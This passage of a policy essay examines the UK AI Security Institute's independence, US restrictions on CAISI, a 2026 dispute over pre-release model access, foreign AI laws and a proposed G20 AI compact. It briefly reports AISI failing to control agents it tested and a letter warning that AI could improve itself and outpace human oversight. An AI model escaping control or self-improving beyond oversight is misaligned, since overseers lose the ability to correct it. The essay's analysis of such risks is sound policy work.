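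One remedy is to make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund and oversee but which runs its own affairs. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues recommended this in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (2024), after a meeting of experts in Oxford. They thought it would let the institute keep advancing the science and exerting influence on the government's behalf. Smakman and Davies go further and want AISI to have a basis in statute, as the HFEA does. A minister could not abolish or rename the HFEA without a change in the law.

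The case against moving AISI further from central government is mostly practical. AISI designed its hardest cyber ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a more distant body might find such joint work harder. Its letter also reached the prime minister and the public within a day. An institute outside the centre of government might be freer to write such a letter but less likely to get an answer. Wherever AISI is placed, a statutory duty to publish its main findings, except for dangerous details, would protect the part of its independence that matters most to foreign readers.

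### CAISI's changes

The American institute shows what can happen without that protection. When it became CAISI in June 2025, NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026). CAISI has since been given a third name, but its parent agency is the same, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact.

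Other decisions in 2026 did more damage. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April, four days into the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

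In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article and describes the instruction as a pause while the government implemented a new executive order.

Politicians from both parties objected. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify the removal of Burns and another leader, Chris Falls, as well as the missing agreements and the blocked reports. He complained that CAISI still had no permanent director and was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content.

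CAISI has continued to publish. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3, which came out in August, as well as a joint exercise with AISI. CAISI has also drafted guidance on measuring uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The Network's best-practice document does not cover uplift, so other institutes may well adopt the American approach to measuring it.

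But both GLM models are Chinese. If CAISI publishes its findings on foreign models but not on American ones, readers abroad cannot tell whether the American models did better or officials withheld bad results. Its guidance can still spread, because other evaluators can judge a method on its merits, whereas they have to take an assessment partly on trust.

AISI has so far been more open than CAISI. It published the Zero Energy result within weeks of GPT-6.2 Astra's release, and earlier in the year it described its own failure to control agents it was testing. But this openness is a habit, and British ministers could end it about as easily as American officials restricted CAISI.

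### Dependence on the companies

Critics also worry that AISI has a reason not to annoy AI companies, because it needs their permission to test a model before release. Companies can bypass AISI, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was about to happen again.

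Some of AISI's senior staff also came from the companies whose models it tests. The six members of the HFEA's 2016 panel had no direct interest in mitochondrial donation, but choosing a frontier AI panel by the same standard would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. Smakman and Davies want regulators and independent bodies to lead the design of tests, so that companies cannot shape the measures used to judge them. AISI partly meets this aim because it builds its own tasks and ranges.

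There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to please a company. Its reports on models' hacking abilities are not strong evidence of independence, because a company may not mind a report that its model is extremely capable. Its work on safeguards is better evidence, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can have welcomed the publicity about weaknesses in their safeguards.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that cooperation gave AISI knowledge that no law would have given it. OpenAI let it test models with the safeguards off, and Caputo and colleagues judged the cooperative approach effective. German industry groups and researchers similarly asked for an institute separate from the regulators, so that developers would trust it.

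A regulator can build expertise without voluntary cooperation. Drug companies give the FDA confidential trial data because they cannot sell in the United States otherwise. The agency built its expertise by reading that data, but this took decades. In 2023 a law could have forced a company to hand over a model, but the British government had few people who would have known what to do with it. Cooperation was the faster way to learn, and it helped AISI recruit people who wanted to work on the newest systems.

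AISI would also keep some of its value if the companies stopped cooperating. It can download open-weight models without asking anyone, and in July 2026 these were four to seven months behind the best closed models. As long as the gap stays about that size, an institute with no access to closed models could still warn other governments about each new ability several months after it first appeared.

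## AI safety institutes, foreign developers and foreign laws

A British rule on embryos reaches most of the people it is meant for, but a rule on frontier AI would reach few of the leading developers, since most are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. In autumn 2026 the American government interrupted AISI's voluntary access to American developers' models.

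### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Earlier in the year, the US government had already stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, and AISI did not receive it. The company wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

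On 24 September Politico reported a broader request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber security policy. The office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". But AISI had published its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it had exceptions.

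On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, presents the change as part of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days earlier, President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The story gives no official reason for the reversal.

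The two newspaper reports are seventeen days apart, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri also say the interruption lasted seventeen days. Both decisions must have been made somewhat before the press learned of them, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter than that. By the end of November, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so cooperation with at least one of the two companies had recovered.

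Britain did not cause the interruption, and the American government ended it. A British law requiring developers to share their models would not have solved the problem, because an American company would have had to disobey that law, ignore a White House request, or keep its model out of Britain, which would probably have been the cheapest option.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Two days after the Telegraph's report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked them how they worked with AISI.

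The committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. It found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table lists each gap with a judgement of how far a British law could close it, based on where the activity takes place.

| Gap | How far a British law could reach |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds | Fully, since Parliament can write definitions by itself |
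| No legal power to obtain models for testing | Developers that want to sell in Britain |
| No independent check on companies' safety claims | Developers that want to sell in Britain |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release | Hardly at all, since most of this happens abroad |
| No duty to show evidence of safety before release | Developers that want to sell in Britain |
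| No duty to report incidents | Incidents in Britain, and those abroad only as a condition of sale |
| No power to restrict or stop a model's use | Use in Britain |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Hardly at all for models that foreign companies publish for download |
| Weak liability and redress | Harm in Britain, if the company has assets that a court can reach |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | People who work in Britain |

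Defining acceptable harm may be politically the hardest gap to close, although it looks the easiest. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Warnock committee had to define an embryo's "special status", but it could use the primitive streak to turn that idea into a number of days. AI has no equivalent marker, so Parliament would have to choose a threshold, such as a score on a hacking test, and revise it as the tests improved.

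The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee does not think any single kind of law would be enough, and sets out five approaches that might have to work together: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also thinks Britain could sell its expertise in testing AI to other countries and gain influence over how the technology develops.

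The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI because it hopes to protect AISI's voluntary access and ability to recruit specialists. Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already called in September for a new body with enforcement powers to oversee the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

Separating AISI from the regulator would not fully protect companies' cooperation with AISI. If AISI had to pass its findings to the regulator, companies would soon treat its visits as inspections. If AISI could not share its findings, the regulator would have to decide without the best evidence in government, or hire its own testers from the same small group of specialists. The Warnock committee did not face this choice, since the HFEA could license embryo research without persuading researchers to give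 it access.

### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers were already taking a narrower approach. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, in a letter that the government was still considering every possible intervention (Narayan, 2026). Three weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to MPs, he argued that Britain could not rely only on developers to assess their own risks (Narayan, 2026). He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect essential services from new threats.

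The bill tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water. It extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment. Its purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would settle the details in later regulations, after consulting industry.

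*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article that opposes the clause, describes much broader powers. In Smith's reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can take wide powers without using them immediately. Smith's complaint that Parliament had little time to examine the powers is fair whichever account is closer to the truth.

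The clause reaches foreign companies through their British customers. If an energy company builds its systems on a particular model, the developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. Ministers had also tabled amendments in August that would let them order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier or to remove its equipment. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that these powers are adapted from the ones Britain used to restrict the Chinese company Huawei's equipment in 5G networks. Together the amendments could let Britain shut a developer out of part of its market, which is how the FDA makes foreign drug companies follow American rules. But that market is much smaller than the American one, and the bill concerns cyber security, so it would not obviously cover a model that helped someone make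 a biological weapon.

According to Hansard, a peer pointed out in the House of Lords on 4 June that ministers were legislating on cyber security but hesitating over AI safety. The October clause brings a little AI safety into the cyber security bill, which had not become law by 30 November.

### Whether a law would cost Britain access

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a wider law on 6 December. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed a legal duty to test models independently before release, and thought no country could pass such a law alone. He worried mainly that Britain would lose access to frontier models. Officials similarly feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

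Reynolds's claim that no country could do it alone is wrong if he meant passing a law, because South Korea and the state of California both have AI laws in force. His claim is more defensible if he meant that one country's law cannot slow a race between American and Chinese companies. Byrne's claim is legally correct, since Parliament can set conditions for anything sold in Britain, but it leaves out models that nobody sells. A Chinese developer that puts a model online for anyone to download does not need British customers, so British terms of sale would affect only the businesses that use the model.

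Two kinds of access are in dispute, and the evidence on each is different. The first is the public's ability to use new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI comparing releases in Europe with those in the United States. Developers delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU, which had a general AI law, and 7% in Britain, which did not, a gap of only four percentage points.

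The comparison is only a rough guide to what a British law would do. Companies have more reason to accept the EU's rules because its market is much larger, so Britain might lose more than 4% of releases if its rules were equally demanding. The few models that companies held back might also be the most capable ones, which matter most to the people defending hospitals and banks against hackers. But privacy and competition rules may explain some of the European delays, in which case the AI law has a smaller effect than the difference suggests.

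The second kind is AISI's access to models before release, which it lost in September even though Britain had no AI law. Still, companies seem to value dealing with a body that cannot punish them. AISI took part in the release of Claude Mythos while the German government, which applies the EU's AI Act, had no access at first. But this is weak evidence of that preference, because the European Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on such models.

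The effect of a law would depend heavily on what it required. If Britain asked developers only for documents and incident reports that they already had to produce for California or the EU, complying would cost them almost nothing, and a company that withdrew over it would lose its British customers for no gain. A duty to hand over every model for testing before release would add delay and could conflict with an instruction from Washington. Reynolds's warning applies much more to a testing law than to a reporting law.

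People in government also disagree about whether testing could become normal without a law. In the same week as Reynolds's interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm. A norm in the broad sense does not need a statute. For example, American scientists stopped growing embryos at 14 days without one, but they were following their own profession's guidelines and had no rival company about to publish first.

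### What foreign laws take from the institutes

Other governments have passed AI laws since AISI was founded, and some could have written its methods into those laws. The table covers the main laws on advanced AI. It includes Japan because Japanese officials have worked directly with an American framework.

| Place | Law and status | Reference to the institutes' work |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, in force since August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them in August 2026 | Names no national institute. Its code of practice asks for similar kinds of test |
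| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Names no institute. Companies must explain how they use national and international standards |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Follows California's approach closely |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, with a grace period before fines | Provides for the country's own AI safety institute |
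| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025, which has no penalties for companies | None in the Act. Japanese and American officials published a comparison of their guidelines |

AISI cannot have had much influence on the EU's AI Act, because the Commission proposed it in April 2021 and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, a month after AISI opened. The code of practice came later, in July 2025. Under the code, developers of the most capable models are expected to test for misuse of biological and chemical knowledge, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. AISI works on most of the same risks, but so do most of the large developers, so the overlap is not enough to establish that the code's drafters got the list from AISI.

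The people involved are a better clue. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped to create AISI as an adviser to a British technology secretary, was a vice-chair of one of the expert groups that drafted the code. The group's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also led the international review of AI safety science that Britain commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The EU's experts therefore knew AISI's work well and probably learned something from it, as Britain's gene therapy committee probably did from the RAC when it drew the same line. But this doesn't show that any particular sentence in the code came from Britain.

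California's law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and to report serious safety incidents to a state office. It does not require testing by an institute, though a company could cite tests by AISI or CAISI in its framework. Technical guidance often gains legal force in this way, when a legislature requires companies to account for recognised standards and companies use the guidance as one of those standards. The Network's best-practice document could enter American law by this route without legislators reviewing it.

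New York took much of its approach from California. Its legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, and the governor agreed to sign it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble the Californian law. The companies had lobbied for one set of duties instead of two. California had leverage because many of the leading American developers have their headquarters there. A British rule would have had to reach companies based abroad, which had no reason to treat it as their home rule.

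South Korea's AI Basic Act has the clearest link to a safety institute, though the institute is South Korea's own. The Act lets the science minister run an AI safety institute that studies risks, develops evaluation methods and cooperates with other countries. The institute had opened in November 2024, a month before the legislature passed the Act. South Korea took up an idea that Britain had promoted, then gave its own institute a basis in statute, which Britain's AISI still lacks.

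In 2024 Japan's AI safety institute and the American standards agency NIST published a comparison of NIST's framework for managing AI risks with Japan's guidelines for business. It lets a Japanese company see which parts of one satisfy the other. NIST published its framework in January 2023, before either country had a safety institute. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an early American text reached Japan, but it doesn't show whether the institutes that came later had any influence.

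Of the three levels of adoption, the institutes' work has mostly reached citation and practice in other countries. None of these five laws requires developers to follow AISI's methods. AISI's software and testing advice spread among people who test models, and these testers may eventually write the technical standards that laws refer to.

### The European Union as a rival early regulator

The EU also claims to have gone first, and it can compel developers to comply. It has about 450 million people, compared with Britain's 69 million. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers, test their models, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

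The Brussels effect, by which global companies follow a large market's rules everywhere, applies less well to AI than to chemicals. Bradford argues that rules spread this way when production is hard to divide between markets. A chemical company would need a second production line to make a different product for Europe, but an AI company can withhold a model from one continent by changing a setting. The 11% of releases that arrived late or not at all show that companies do this.

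Safety testing, however, is hard to split by country, because a developer that has measured whether its model can help build a weapon can use the result everywhere. The same is true of a written safety framework or a system for recording incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code, and they can reuse most of the resulting work in other countries, as drug companies reuse a large trial. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to its models. European influence is therefore likely to be strongest over how companies prepare a model and weakest over where they release it.

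Another of Bradford's conditions is the will to regulate strictly, and the EU has wavered on this. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models in place, but it gave developers reason to think that European rules could loosen under pressure.

Britain is better placed to supply methods to more powerful regulators than to compete with the EU to write the rules. The Commission needs evaluators who can tell a good test from a bad one, and AISI has more experience of testing unreleased models than any other body in Europe. Canada won its place among the leading cosmetics regulators in a similar way. However, the EU would get most of the credit and have the final say over what the methods were used for.

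### The AISI letter and the plan for a G20 agreement

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. On 22 September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He met President Trump at the United Nations that day, two days before Politico reported the White House's request to the developers.

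The plan became more urgent after a letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, dated 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to the committee of select committee chairs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They called it highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could build a more capable successor with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

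The letter therefore warns of a possibility without forecasting it. Burnham went a little further, telling MPs that the prospect seemed to have come much closer in recent months. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That figure could partly reflect better detection or more willingness to report, but it was more concrete than anything in the letter.

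Burnham wants the G20 to agree on what he calls a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People keep control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
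- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second guardrail would be the easiest to agree on, because California and the EU already have laws on disclosure and incident reports. The third has a partial precedent in the EU's code, although Burnham's suggestion that the experts might work inside the laboratories goes further. The first is the most important and the hardest to turn into a rule. AISI has doubts about current safety methods, so a government could sign up to human control without anyone being able to show that a company had achieved it. Countries could accept the 14-day limit easily because nobody was able to break it, so compliance was not in doubt.

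Under the plan, AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. These would be the closest AISI has come to originating a rule, although the Prime Minister's Office describes them as a basis for discussion. Burnham is also opening the institute's expertise to other countries. Australia used the HFEA's scientific reviews in that way, and governments without their own testers might welcome the same help with AI.

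Burnham told MPs that Britain's role was to bring others together, and did not present the British approach as one that everybody must adopt. Byrne's committee wants something firmer, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A convention could bind governments in law, whereas a G20 agreement would bind them only politically. But the countries that matter most can stay out of a treaty, as Britain and Germany did with the Oviedo Convention.

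The compact faces the same difficulty. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails but argues that Britain needs the United States and China to join. Under an agreement without them, Britain could ask for access but not insist on it, as was the case in September.

The G20 includes China, which the International Network of safety institutes does not. American policy has also moved, as the October reversal and the new demand for incident reports suggest, and Burnham was careful to credit Trump with the word "guardrails". But the US and China have been drifting apart on AI (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Chatham House argued in March 2026 that both countries put national advantage before cooperation, which made coordination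 close to impossible for now. It advised governments to prepare for a crisis caused by AI and plan how to use the aftermath to reach an agreement.

A smaller group of countries could start without the two largest powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Acting together would give them more leverage over companies. A company might leave one $20 million market to avoid $50 million in compliance costs. If ten such markets had the same rule, leaving them all would lose the company $200 million, so it would have good reason to comply.

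This would work only if the group held together, and each member would be tempted to drop the rule in return for earlier access to new models. It would also not affect models that developers give away. The British government has not yet decided to make such a rule at home, and Reynolds rejected one six days after Burnham set out his guardrails. Other governments may ask why they should accept independent checks on developers as an international commitment when the country proposing them has not put them into its own law.
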